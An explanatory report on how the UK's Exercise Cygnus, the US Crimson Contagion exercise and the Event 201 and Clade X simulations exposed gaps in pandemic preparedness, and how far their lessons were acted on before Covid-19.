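| Bennachie | December 2004, Scotland | SARS | Little resilience in almost all services; too many inconsistent plans |
| Winter Willow | January–February 2007, UK | Influenza | Difficulty distributing antivirals; a need for close liaison between the UK's governments |
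| Welsh part of Cygnus | 2014, Wales | Influenza | Too little capacity in adult social care |
| Ebola surge exercise | March 2015, England | Ebola | Specialist centres confident about one patient, but serious difficulties with several |

SARS, a severe respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus, spread to many countries in 2002 and 2003, but Britain had only one confirmed case. The 2009 influenza pandemic was milder than planners had feared. Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response, called it "proportionate and effective" but warned that a more severe pandemic would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. Hallett thought the mild pandemic had given the UK's governments a false sense of security.

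Finding the same problems in several exercises does not prove that officials did nothing between them. By 2009 the UK had stockpiles of protective equipment and antivirals. Organisers write scenarios to put services under extreme pressure, so shortages of beds and staff are unsurprising, since almost any health service would run short at some level of demand.

The smaller problems are harder to excuse. Sorting out the plans for infectious diseases, for example, would have taken staff time but no new hospitals. In 2004, Scottish participants wanted someone to simplify and update a "plethora" of them. Twelve years later, a participant in Cygnus complained that there were too many plans and wondered whether they contradicted one another.

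In 2007, Winter Willow exposed problems in getting antivirals to the public, and in 2016 participants in Cygnus again called for clearer arrangements. By June 2020, NHS England had agreed in principle to identify collection points before a pandemic and had shared a draft specification with its regional leads, but officials were still reviewing a proposal for choosing likely sites.

### One meeting of ministers

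On 21 February 2017, Theresa May chaired a meeting on pandemic influenza. The ministers met as the National Security Council's subcommittee on threats, hazards, resilience and contingencies. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Minutes of a Meeting* (2023) gives the date and lists those present, including the chancellor, Philip Hammond, and Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary and later prime minister during Covid-19.

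May told her colleagues that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk facing the country. The ministers agreed on several sensible steps, according to Hallett. The government would consider whether asking people in non-essential jobs to stay at home could slow the spread of a virus. Planners would examine pandemics with different characteristics, and officials would look at "more radical measures" to control transmission.

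But Hallett found that the ministers did not mention the exercise's main conclusion, that the UK was not ready for a severe pandemic. This may be partly because Public Health England did not sign its report until July, five months after the meeting, so ministers may not have had the final wording. That would not explain why nobody told them the substance of the report, since the exercise had ended in October and Hunt had chaired one of its COBR meetings.

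Hallett found that the ministers' subcommittee never met again. By January 2020 the government had in effect abolished it.

### The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board

In March 2017, officials from the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health set up the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry out the ministers' programme. A government presentation in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's evidence divides the Board's work into five areas: hospital surge and triage, community care, excess deaths, the resilience of essential industries, and coordination across government. The Board was to meet every quarter and report to the ministerial subcommittee.

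Under its work plan of April 2017, officials were to write guidance for reorganising health services in a pandemic, assess how many deaths local services could manage and check whether sectors such as food and transport could cope with staff absence. They were also to draft emergency legislation and work more closely with local resilience forums. All of this was due by early 2018.

Hallett identified three important omissions from the plan: keeping non-essential workers at home, planning for pandemics with different characteristics, and the more radical measures to control transmission. Ministers had discussed all three in February. The Board's task list thus covered coping with large numbers of sick and dying people, but not the ministers' ideas for keeping those numbers down.

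Later evidence suggests that the ideas did not come up again. Emma Reed took charge of emergency preparedness at the health department in February 2018. According to a summary of her evidence by NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, she was not aware of any conversations about planning for self-isolation, border closures or mass quarantine.

The Board soon had trouble keeping to its timetable. In August 2017, Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat, warned the national security adviser that the programme lacked resources. She said the main risk to its work was pressure on staff at the Department of Health.

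Work still progressed in 2018. Early in the year, the communities department held four workshops with more than 70 representatives of local resilience forums, and two further meetings followed in May and September. That September, NHS England also sponsored an exercise on primary care, which Cygnus had not covered. Exercise Pica looked at how family doctors and other primary care services would cope with pandemic influenza.

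Unrealistic expectations of the military had been one of the clearest problems in the exercise. At one Board meeting, the Ministry of Defence asked other departments for more information about the help they might want from the armed forces, according to minutes published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The departments had not yet told it enough to plan for that help.

With the first year nearly over, officials prepared to ask ministers for a second year of work. Their paper, in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Update to the National Security Council (Threats, Hazards, Resilience and Contingencies)* (2023), proposed another phase across government. In April 2018, Hunt and the Cabinet Office minister, David Lidington, wrote to subcommittee members that much had been achieved but there was "more to do" to reach an acceptable level of preparedness. They promised another update in early 2019, a year after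 the original deadline for completing the work.

The Board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Officials had moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. When the Board met again, its members recognised that they needed to "re-invigorate" it. They next met on 23 January 2020, more than three weeks after China reported the cluster of cases in Wuhan.

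Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, four months before the meetings stopped. He told the Inquiry that officials had informed him about Cygnus and the Board. "I found that reassuring," he said, because he believed there was "a structure, a resourced structure to make it happen". Hammond had warned about the lack of resources a year before Hancock took office. Hancock knew from the Board's existence that someone had been given the job, but to find out whether it was being done, he would have needed to know which lessons were complete and when the Board had last met.

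### Eight complete, fourteen not

The government's June 2020 progress table classed eight lessons as fully addressed and six as partly addressed, while work on the other eight was "still ongoing". The often-quoted figure of 14 incomplete lessons combines the last two groups.

One of the lessons counted as completed was about surge arrangements for hospitals. Officials had written two internal briefing papers, which the chief medical officer and other senior advisers had approved, but NHS England had not finished the guidance for hospital staff. Its *Pandemic Influenza Briefing Paper* (2017), dated 8 September and marked confidential, described that guidance as a draft under further development. NHS England was still developing it when the Board met in November 2019, and intended to publish it only when a pandemic made it necessary.

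It is also doubtful whether two other lessons marked complete really were. One recommended regular meetings between the health ministers and chief medical officers of the UK's four nations. Officials marked it complete, noting that such meetings were taking place as part of the response to Covid-19. The other was on staff absence. Officials had written a checklist to help businesses prepare, but had paused plans to send it out because companies had more urgent government messages to read.

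More work appears to have been done on some of the incomplete lessons than their status suggests. Officials listed the strategy for antivirals as ongoing because they kept it under constant review and could not settle the final details until they knew the strain of influenza. The UK had a stockpile of the drugs, and Public Health England tested twice a year the national service for distributing them. The table also combined several departments' work under a single lesson. On national planning, for example, transport and prison officials had finished their part, but others had not.

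The count of 14 therefore shows roughly how much paperwork remained, but it is a poor measure of the country's capacity to respond. The hospital surge lesson was one of the eight successes, but the work was unfinished, so it would not have counted as learned under the UK's later guidance.

Progress on the four broad learning outcomes was just as uneven:

- Officials had not written the concept of operations. They had left it until last because it was supposed to bring together all the other plans, and then paused it for Operation Yellowhammer.
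- They had drafted a pandemic bill, which became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020.
- To understand public reactions, they relied on "sleeping contracts", agreements with researchers to begin work once a pandemic started. These included telephone surveys, which the government used during Covid-19. Public Health England had suggested research that could inform plans beforehand.
- Work on surge capacity had produced plans for hospitals, social care and excess deaths, but many remained unfinished.

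Scotland tracked its progress separately, and when Covid-19 arrived its government had not completed 8 of the 22 recommendations. The unfinished ones included updating the 2011 strategy, expanding social care capacity and checking that protective masks fitted the staff who would wear them. The UK table also lists eight lessons as "ongoing", but it covers different work and dates from several months later. Scotland's preparedness board met every two months until November 2018, then did not meet again until June 2019.

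Wales and Northern Ireland also left work unfinished. According to Hallett, the Welsh board had apparently been waiting for its UK counterpart to update the 2011 strategy. In Northern Ireland, officials paused revisions to their guidance on health and social care surges for all of 2019 and had not resumed them when the pandemic began.

### Four years to publication

Public Health England prepared the Cygnus report for the health department, which did not intend to publish it. But the distribution list included all local resilience forums, and officials planned to put the report on ResilienceDirect, a restricted website for emergency planners. Yet the Local Government Association, which represents councils, told the Inquiry that it had not known the report's conclusions. It obtained the report only after another organisation took legal action in 2020.

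The eight forums that had taken part were all on the report's distribution list, but those responsible for social care in each council would not necessarily see it. Peters reported in *Lloyd*, a news story for the local government magazine The MJ, that the lessons had been "kept secret" from local government, which is a little too sweeping. According to Hallett, the Royal College of Nursing and private care home companies were also unable to learn from the report. The plan for emptying hospital beds had depended on those companies, and participants had struggled to get information from them.

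The association did not learn until autumn 2022 that the government had also held Exercise Alice, a 2016 exercise on a coronavirus outbreak.

The public first heard about Cygnus's findings in March 2020. The Sunday Telegraph reported that the NHS had failed a test of its ability to withstand a pandemic, and that the government had considered the results too sensitive to publish. PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic* repeated the newspaper's account of shortages of protective equipment, critical care beds and mortuary space. The Commons had passed emergency coronavirus legislation the previous week, and the first national lockdown had just begun.

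In May, someone leaked the 57-page report to The Guardian, and readers could see its warnings about surge capacity and social care. By then, more than 30,000 people in the UK had died after testing positive for the virus, according to figures quoted by The London Economic.

The government published the report on 20 October 2020, four years to the day after the exercise ended. It removed some passages, which it said was in line with the Freedom of Information Act. In a statement to Parliament that day, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020), ministers said that they had "acted on each" of the 22 recommendations. Their officials had classed 14 as incomplete four months earlier, so "acted on" included unfinished work.

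Some MPs still suspected that the government had not published everything. In November, one asked the health secretary whether he would publish the full findings. Two months later, Churchill (2021), in *Exercise Cygnus*, answered for the health department that the October document was "the complete report" and contained all the lessons. It listed all 22 but did not show how many the government had completed.

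## What did Crimson Contagion find months before Covid-19?

Participants in Crimson Contagion were unsure who could give orders in a pandemic and who would pay for the response. American officials had far less time to act on these findings than British officials had after Cygnus, because the final report had not yet been issued when doctors in Wuhan saw their first Covid-19 cases. By March 2020, the same departments had to settle the questions of authority and funding during the Covid-19 pandemic.

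### Four days in August

Robert Kadlec, the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response at the US health department (HHS), directed the exercise. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Robert P. Kadlec* (2022), he told a House subcommittee that he had been "particularly adamant" about holding it because there had been no pandemic exercise since 2009.

Crimson Contagion was unusually large, but its subject, influenza, was familiar from other federal exercises. *Biodefense* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, counted 74 exercises on biological emergencies between 2009 and 2019 that involved more than one federal department. Of the 71 whose scenario the office could establish, 22 dealt with naturally occurring influenza.

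The functional exercise in August followed the two tabletops and the seminar held earlier that year. Twelve states, 19 federal departments and agencies, and 87 hospitals took part, and more than 35 emergency operations centres opened for it. Controllers in Washington played the roles of absent states and agencies.

The scenario, described in HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), began with tourists who fell ill in China and flew home from Lhasa. They carried a new strain of H7N9 bird influenza that spread easily between people. Doctors found the first American case in Chicago, and the exercise opened 47 days later, with cases still rising. Forecasters in the scenario expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, 7.7 million to need hospital treatment and 586,000 to die.

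Participants had some advantages that officials responding to Covid-19 would lack. Existing antiviral drugs worked against the fictional virus, and the government had stockpiled a vaccine that didn't match the strain but could serve as a first dose.

### A lead agency that could not give orders

When FEMA needs another department's help in a disaster, it issues a "mission assignment", which directs that department to do a job and pays for it from the Disaster Relief Fund. The government's plans made HHS the lead agency in a pandemic and gave FEMA a supporting role. But HHS could not issue mission assignments and had no comparable fund.

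A 2016 presidential directive allowed a department such as HHS to take the lead but gave it no means of directing or paying other departments. HHS could buy their help under the Economy Act of 1932, but only if it had the money, and only for services it had the legal authority to provide itself. Meanwhile, a 2003 directive still put the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes FEMA, in charge of coordinating federal operations.

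Some officials interpreted this to mean that HHS led the whole response, while others thought that HHS led on health and FEMA managed the wider consequences. They used the second interpretation in the exercise, and it caused trouble almost at once. HHS and FEMA each sent the White House briefings for senior leaders, and people were unsure which version was official. FEMA asked HHS what support it should request from other departments and often got no answer before the exercise ended. On the third day, 24 departments and agencies joined an online meeting of a National Security Council group, and some still did not know which agency was in charge.

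HHS recommended rewriting the pandemic plans with FEMA. Under the new plans, departments would work under a unified command and use FEMA's national and regional offices.

Officials put together something similar in March 2020, during the emergency. HHS led at first, and its secretary, Alex Azar, chaired the White House's coronavirus task force until Vice-President Mike Pence replaced him in late February. On 13 March, agencies issued an adapted version of the 2018 pandemic plan, with options for either HHS or FEMA to lead. Six days later, FEMA took charge of the response. Its administrator led a "Unified Coordination Group" with Kadlec and a representative of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to Stienstra and Reese, in *FEMA's Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response*, FEMA had never reported using such a group to manage a nationwide response.

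The arrangement did not end the confusion. Officials from five of the six FEMA regions and eight of the ten states that GAO interviewed described early problems coordinating emergency management with public health, especially over supplies. FEMA's *COVID-19 Initial Assessment Report* (2021) acknowledged "gaps and shortcomings in our plans, procedures, and policies".

It is less certain how much HHS's lack of power to task other departments mattered. In GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024), HHS officials said no agency had ever refused a request to work with them, and that existing guidance had been enough. They had used agreements with the Department of Defense to obtain protective equipment and tests during the pandemic. This suggests goodwill could partly replace legal authority. But a willing department still needs someone to pay for its work, and HHS had very little money available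 at the start.

### Ten billion dollars at once

HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion in new money as soon as scientists identified a pandemic strain as severe as the one in the scenario. Manufacturing vaccines alone would cost $6.2 billion. The Public Health Emergency Fund could not cover this, because Congress had rarely put money into it, and never much. HHS would have to request an emergency appropriation, and it warned that the money could take two months or more to arrive. In that time, other countries could buy up the available masks, drugs and tests.

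The alternative was FEMA's Disaster Relief Fund. The Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, lets a president release money from the fund by declaring an "emergency" or a "major disaster". Participants doubted that either would work. The Act's definition of a major disaster does not mention pandemics. The only precedents for using the Act to control a disease were two emergency declarations in 2000, when West Nile virus reached New York and New Jersey. HHS concluded that a nationwide declaration was unlikely and that the fund was probably unavailable.

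This proved wrong. President Donald Trump declared a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act on 13 March 2020, and by 11 April he had approved major disaster declarations for all 50 states, without Congress having amended the definition. The obstacle in August had been legal uncertainty, and government lawyers could have worked on it that autumn.

Even with the declarations, HHS would have needed an appropriation from Congress for purchases such as vaccines. It had pointed out that the fund was unlikely to cover things Congress normally finances through the department's own budget.

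Congress acted much faster than HHS had feared. The White House asked for emergency money on 24 February, and Trump signed the first act, worth about $8.3 billion, on 6 March. The far larger CARES Act followed on 27 March. More time had passed before the request. In the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Interview of Dr. Robert Kadlec* (2022), Kadlec recalled that senior HHS staff first discussed the pneumonia cases in Wuhan in the first days of January, about seven weeks before the White House asked for money.

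The government did have one small reserve that CDC could draw on for urgent outbreaks. GAO's June 2020 report on the pandemic put the amount available at $105 million, about 1% of the $10 billion contingency fund that HHS had recommended after the exercise.

Kadlec testified that waiting for the CARES Act money hurt the government's efforts to get protective equipment, because "those with cash in hand" were already buying the limited supply. It also delayed contracts for vaccines, treatments and tests. HHS had predicted something close to this, although Kadlec had a reason to stress it: he was asking Congress to create a standing fund.

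During the exercise, Illinois and Chicago asked to spend existing federal health grants on the response. HHS and CDC agreed orally to relax the rules for 30 days but did not confirm it in writing, and without written approval states could not have used the money.

### Masks and the national stockpile

American hospitals bought much of their equipment from abroad and kept little in reserve. HHS found that the country could not make enough of almost any medical product it would need in an influenza pandemic, including vaccines, syringes and N95 masks. Imports would not fill the gap, because other countries would need the same goods at the same time and would keep their own supplies.

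The mask shortage began long before the exercise. The Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medicines and equipment, sent out tens of millions of N95 masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and the government never fully replaced them. Kadlec's office modelled the need for masks in 2015 and reviewed the work because of Crimson Contagion. It estimated that health workers would need between 600 million and 3.5 billion masks, depending on whether the virus spread from one area or reached the whole country at once. In early March 2020, the stockpile held about 12 million N95s, or 2% of the lower estimate.

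Kadlec told the Select Subcommittee that when he took over the stockpile from CDC in October 2018, it was underfunded by at least $3 billion to $4 billion. He asked for more money, partly to replenish supplies such as N95s, but the White House's budget office did not think he needed it. The stockpile's budget also had to cover supplies other than masks. About 30 million doses of the influenza drug Tamiflu were due to expire within two years, and Kadlec replaced them with a generic version at $35 a course rather than buy a newer drug at $180.

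The subcommittee's staff asked Kadlec about press reports that he had cut spending on infectious diseases to pay for defences against biological weapons. He said the reports were probably wrong, because Congress specified what he could spend each part of his budget on. By that account, his office could not move money into masks on its own, even after the exercise had shown the shortage.

In early 2020, demand quickly exceeded what the stockpile held, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *GAO reports to Congress on COVID-19 response*. GAO (2020) attributed the shortages of protective equipment and testing supplies to high global demand and very low US production. Other countries also held back supplies, as HHS had expected. According to a Department of Homeland Security analysis that staff read out at Kadlec's interview, China cut its exports of surgical masks by an estimated 48% and surgical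 gowns by an estimated 71% in January 2020.

The government had a legal tool for this problem, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets it put its own orders ahead of a company's other orders. At the August exercise, participants could not work out whether or how they could use the act to obtain medical supplies. Trump invoked it on 18 March 2020. By June, HHS had used it to prioritize at least eight contracts, which were to supply more than 150,000 ventilators by the end of the year at a cost of $2 billion.

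These orders came too late for the first wave of patients. The largest, placed in April, was for 43,000 ventilators from Philips, which had delivered 2,524 of them to the stockpile by 12 June. The Department of Defense paid 3M $76 million to help it produce another 78 million N95s by October. If officials had settled in the autumn of 2019 how to use the Act, such orders could have come some weeks earlier, but manufacturers would still have needed time to build factories.

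### How states asked for supplies

States also struggled to get the supplies the federal government did have. There was no standard form for requesting masks, antivirals or ventilators from HHS, so officials wrote requests as short essays, and the people reading them could not always tell what the states wanted. Many requests went unacknowledged, so states sent them again, which created duplicates and confusion over which version was current.

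CDC controlled the stockpiled influenza vaccine, while two separate parts of Kadlec's office controlled the national stockpile and everything else. Each tracked its supplies in a different system. States did not know whether to write to CDC, to Kadlec's office or to both.

One state asked for all the ventilators and vaccine doses it believed the federal government had already set aside for it. It wanted to place the ventilators in hospitals before cases peaked. HHS refused after assessing conditions in the state itself. The state had not planned for a refusal because it thought it was responsible for judging its own needs.

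HHS suggested some simple remedies, such as having the stockpile's managers write a request form or adopt the one FEMA already used. It also recommended publishing a strategy for deciding between states' requests, which would have required harder choices about who should go without.

State officials told GAO that in the early months of Covid-19 they could not find out what the national stockpile contained. In one state, the supplies that arrived did not match what the federal government had announced. Most cities in a March survey of 213 mayors did not have enough test kits, masks and ventilators and could not get them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HHS lapsed testing data collection and supply distribution due to COVID-19 pandemic*. In April, the National Governors Association criticised the lack of federal coordination. Kadlec's office and FEMA replied that these views did not represent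 the whole response.

HHS had warned that it would have to compete with other countries for supplies. In March and April, governors complained that they were also bidding against one another and FEMA for the same masks and ventilators. States turned to the open market when the stockpile could not supply them, so a better request form would not have prevented the bidding. With one, though, states might have learned sooner that they would have to buy supplies themselves.

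### Writing the report

Participants held debriefings as soon as the exercise ended. In October 2019, HHS circulated a draft report marked for official use only. The final version's cover is dated January 2020. In a covering message dated 9 December 2019, Kadlec wrote that the commitment participants had shown "will translate into lives saved when we encounter a severe pandemic".

The extra months produced some improvements. The October draft, HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings*, said "some states" were unclear about how the government would distribute stockpiled supplies. Three of the 12 states had raised the problem during the exercise, but nearly all 12 confirmed it at the after-action meeting, and the final version refers to a majority. The final version also weakened a finding in the summary, changing the statement that supply chains "cannot meet" demand in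 a global pandemic to "may not meet", though the body of the report keeps the firmer wording.

The New York Times described the draft in March 2020. HHS released the final report that September in response to a freedom of information request.

Kadlec testified that little more than a month after the exercise, before the paperwork was finished, his staff took several dozen congressional aides from both parties through the scenario and showed them a stockpile facility. The aides worried most about how quickly Congress could provide money and how easily supply chains could break. They had therefore heard two of the main warnings by about the end of September 2019, even if congressional leaders did not grasp the urgency.

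The exercise had exposed how poorly Kadlec's office worked with FEMA, a problem already on record from the 2017 hurricanes, so within months he sent one of his deputies, Edward Gabriel, to work for FEMA's director. By Kadlec's account, Gabriel fell ill and died in early January 2020, just as the outbreak began. Kadlec's head of logistics, whom he had hired in November, resigned in early February.

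HHS officials told GAO that they could not address the exercise's findings because they were busy responding to Covid-19. FEMA officials said that they could not put solutions in place before the response began. This explains the lack of progress from January onwards, but not in the autumn, when HHS was still drafting and agreeing the report.

### What could have changed in five months

HHS did not estimate how long its recommendations would take to carry out. The recommendations on legal authority and funding name the bodies that should act but set no deadlines, and several on supplies do not name anyone. The times in this table are therefore judgements based on what each change would have required.

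| Gap | Change needed | Likely time | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear whether HHS or FEMA led | White House decision and a revised plan | Months | The 2009 pandemic, Ebola and Zika |
| Doubt over the Stafford Act and Defense Production Act | Agreed legal advice | Months | Few precedents for disease |
| No standard request form | Adopt FEMA's form and train states | Months | None identified |
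| No ready money for HHS | Appropriation by Congress | Outside HHS's control | Earlier outbreaks had also needed emergency appropriations |
| Too few masks in the stockpile | Appropriation, then very large orders | A start in months, the rest in years | Stock used in 2009; need modelled in 2015 |
| Too little domestic manufacturing | New factories and buyers to sustain them | Years | Reliance on imports already known |

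The exercise also revealed smaller problems that agencies could have partly fixed before offices across the country closed in March 2020. Federal and state employees who tried to work from home ran into shortages of laptops and limits on how many people could connect to office networks. Many had little or no training in the systems.

Rationing care was harder. In 2009 and 2012, experts convened at HHS's request published guidance on "crisis standards of care", the rules for treating patients when there are not enough staff or equipment for everyone. Ten years after the first guidance, some states in the exercise had detailed plans and others had none. The New England states asked Kadlec's office for help on the first day and had no reply by the end of the fourth day.

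State governments could revise their own plans without waiting for Washington, and participants told HHS that they intended to. Two New Mexico officials later discussed how the exercise's lessons had shaped the state's handling of Covid-19 in *How New Mexico Prepared for COVID-19*, a podcast episode from the research organisation CNA. They had taken part in the response, so their account is not independent evidence, but it suggests that at least one state used the lessons despite federal inaction.

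The federal government did not finish revising its main plan for biological emergencies in time for the first wave of Covid-19. In August 2021, two years after the exercise, officials told GAO that they were still working on it and that the new version would include lessons from both Crimson Contagion and the pandemic.

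## What could Event 201 change, and who was asked to act?

HHS ran Crimson Contagion and would also have to respond to a real pandemic, so it could have closed some of the gaps itself. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, which hosted Event 201 nine weeks later, had to persuade other people to act.

### A board that did not exist

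On 18 October 2019, at the Pierre hotel in New York, 15 people played the members of an imaginary international pandemic board, drawing on their current or former jobs. George Gao headed the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention, Stephen Redd was a deputy director of its American counterpart, and Avril Haines had been deputy director of the CIA. Others came from Lufthansa, Marriott, Johnson & Johnson and Singapore's central bank.

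Nearly 130 invited guests watched Event 201 in person. The public could follow the mock news broadcasts and briefings online, but not the players' discussions. During these, online viewers would have their own moderated discussion, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Players for Event 201, a pandemic exercise, include global business leaders* (2019). The centre later posted video of the players.

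In the scenario, a new coronavirus called CAPS passed from bats to pigs and then to farmers in Brazil. It spread fast in the crowded, poor districts of South American megacities, and air travellers carried it to Portugal, the United States and China. The players joined three months into the outbreak, when more than 500,000 people were infected and there was no prospect of a vaccine within a year. They discussed how to share scarce medicines, whether to maintain trade and travel, where to send emergency money and how to counter false information. After 18 months, 65 million people had died.

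Ryan Morhard, who led the exercise for the World Economic Forum, thought world leaders were not taking pandemics seriously enough and wanted the event to shake them, according to Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump*. Toner told Contagion that an exercise like this takes more than a year to plan and costs "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, paid for Event 201.

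The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security distinguishes exercises like Event 201 from those that test a particular organisation's procedures. The board in New York had no plan, staff or legal powers, and it existed only for the exercise, which ended at lunchtime. Gao and Redd returned to agencies with major responsibilities, but the exercise gave them nothing to carry out there.

The recommendations did not depend much on how the players performed. Three days before the exercise, the centre was already telling the press about "the host's recommendations". At the end of the morning it presented a list of them, which the players generally supported, according to *The next pandemic is out there. Is the private sector ready?*, a Freethink account by a reporter who attended.

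Most of the players also wanted a new body, connected to the World Health Organization (WHO) but outside it, that could take charge in a pandemic. This idea is missing from the published list. Toner described it in Axios' *What pandemic prep experts have learned from this coronavirus so far* and said there had been a plan to work out the details over the following year, but Covid-19 interrupted it.

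### Seven recommendations, no owners

The centre announced the recommendations on 17 January 2020 in a press release, *Call for Public-Private Cooperation for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2020). The three hosts set them out in full in a four-page "call to action", *Public-Private Cooperation for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2020).

| What the hosts wanted | Whom they addressed | Did anyone own it? |
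|---|---|---|
| Plan how to use companies' logistics, distribution and social media in a pandemic | Governments, international organisations, businesses | No. Governments were to approach companies, and the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board could "help monitor" |
| Enlarge international stockpiles of vaccines and drugs | Industry, governments, international organisations | No. The hosts suggested WHO's influenza vaccine contracts as one model |
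| Keep travel and trade going | Countries, international organisations, transport companies | No. Health ministries and other agencies were to start planning with airlines and shipping companies |
| Pay for faster development and surge manufacturing of vaccines, treatments and tests | Governments, especially richer ones | No. They were to coordinate with WHO and two vaccine organisations, CEPI and Gavi |
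| Recognise what pandemics cost and press governments to prepare | Business leaders and shareholders | No. The hosts named no company or trade association |
| Reduce the economic damage from epidemics | International organisations | No. The World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and others were to "explore" ways to provide more money |
| Develop ways to combat false information | Governments and the private sector | No. Health agencies were to work with WHO, and media companies were to suppress false messages |

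None of the seven recommendations includes a sum of money or a date. The closest to a deadline is in the first, under which governments should aim to finalise agreements with companies before the next large pandemic. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent panel that WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018, could have checked on progress, but the hosts did not say whether it had agreed to do so.

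The hosts also gave themselves no task by name. This is a little surprising, because the Gates Foundation had money and the World Economic Forum was in regular contact with the companies the hosts wanted to recruit. Morhard and his colleagues had been building a network to coordinate logistics and regulation in an epidemic since about 2017. He later said everything they had worked on was "not commensurate to what we need".

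A call to action can still be useful if it assigns no one to carry it out. For example, a civil servant who wants money for a stockpile can quote it. But it depends on a reader in the right job choosing to act on it.

### What became of Clade X

The centre had held a similar exercise, Clade X, 17 months before Event 201. It was a day-long tabletop exercise in Washington on 15 May 2018. The players, mostly former senior officials, played American leaders at a series of simulated National Security Council meetings. In the scenario, a fringe group engineered and released a virus that killed 150 million people within a year.

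A member of the team wrote in the World Economic Forum's *6 ways countries can prepare for the next infectious disease pandemic* (2018) that the "catastrophic outcome was not a result of bad choices by the players", and blamed a lack of long-term investment. That is a reasonable view of pandemics, but it also means that the players could not have prevented the catastrophe however well they chose. This is fine in a demonstration but would be a flaw in a test.

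At the end of the day, the centre presented six goals for the United States, which it listed in *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018):

- Produce vaccines and drugs for new diseases within months, not years.
- Lead the way in building a strong global health security system.
- Build a national public health system that can manage a pandemic.
- Plan how to use all of the country's healthcare assets in a catastrophe.
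- Adopt an international strategy for research that increases pandemic risks.
- Prepare the national security community for infectious disease emergencies.

These recommendations were addressed to one recipient rather than the whole world, and one of the players, Susan Brooks, could act on them as a serving member of Congress. That same week, she told a breakfast meeting that Congress should renew the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, the 2006 law behind many federal preparedness programmes. In The Ripon Society's *Brooks Leads Effort to Prepare U.S. for Pandemic Threats*, she complained that companies making emergency drugs had no assurance that anyone would buy them.

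The centre also helped NTI, a non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, put on a version of the scenario for congressional staff. In January 2019 the centre ran another for a commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The players included three members of Congress and Robert Kadlec, who directed Crimson Contagion later that year. According to CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* (2019), much of the discussion afterwards was about renewing the Act and funding preparedness over several years.

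Trump signed the law's renewal in June 2019. Clade X may have helped, but the law was due for renewal anyway, and Brooks had co-founded a congressional group on biological threats three months before the exercise. Renewing the law did not guarantee the money. Kadlec needed no persuading, but the White House's budget office resisted his request for the national stockpile, and nobody from that office took part in January.

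The other goals had mixed results. Companies produced Covid-19 vaccines in under a year, but they relied on emergency money and research done long before the exercise. In 2018, the same year the centre asked for a better-prepared national security community, Trump dismantled the White House office responsible for pandemic preparedness.

Jeremy Konyndyk of the Center for Global Development, another think tank, told Scientific American that biosecurity specialists had often concentrated on vaccines and overlooked the "middle game" of an outbreak, by which he meant finding enough health workers and supplies to test people, treat them, trace their contacts and quarantine them. The third Clade X goal covered some of this, so the exercise's organisers had not missed the problem. But Konyndyk's complaint is about what people discussed afterwards, and a vaccine programme is easier to describe to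 a politician than the repair of several thousand local health departments.

### Was Event 201 ignored?

In Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News from a Coronavirus Pandemic Model* (2020), Robert Bazell, a former television science correspondent who teaches at Yale, wrote that Event 201's seven recommendations, like those from earlier reports, "have been mostly ignored". *When It Strikes, Are We Ready?*, a later article on rehearsing for an asteroid impact, makes a similar charge about Event 201 and Cygnus.

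Event 201 should not be grouped with Cygnus, because governments had far less time to act on its recommendations. After Cygnus, British officials had more than three years, and a board whose job was to carry out the work. The hosts of Event 201 published their recommendations 13 weeks after the exercise and 17 days after China reported the cluster in Wuhan. They had evidently drafted much of the text before China's report, since the footnotes show that they checked their sources in November and early December. Bazell was writing on 16 March, two months after publication, and no government could have built vaccine factories or an international stockpile in that time.

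Bazell was partly right, because some of the advice could have helped even at that late stage. Governments could have called logistics companies in January, or agreed with WHO on consistent public messages. Axios, paraphrasing an April interview with Toner, reported that the partnership between governments and companies, which Event 201 had found essential, "wasn't really seen" in the first three months of the outbreak.

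He was also right about the longer record, because the centre had been giving much the same warning since 2001. The centre's director, Tom Inglesby, thinks its first exercise, on smallpox, helped persuade Congress to act, but that was in the year of the September 11 and anthrax attacks. By 2019 there was no such shock. J. Stephen Morrison of CSIS told FRONTLINE's *I Feel Anguished* that when his own centre published a report on pandemic preparedness that November, White House officials responded with silence and even resistance.

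Event 201 also had trouble reaching people who were not already convinced. One player, Jane Halton, chaired CEPI, which funds vaccines for emerging diseases. Another, Martin Knuchel, handled crises for Lufthansa, which had carried SARS out of Hong Kong and had since trained its crews for outbreaks. Companies without that experience were harder to interest. Press coverage was thin too. According to Full Fact's *Event 201 didn’t predict the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020), the Telegraph appears to have been the only major outlet in Britain to report the exercise.

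### "Predicted" and "planned"

Event 201 became famous in January 2020 through false stories online that health experts had predicted 65 million deaths from the new virus. On 24 January, a week after publishing its recommendations, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security denied making such a prediction and added that the figures it had used for its fictional virus were "not similar" to those for the real one.

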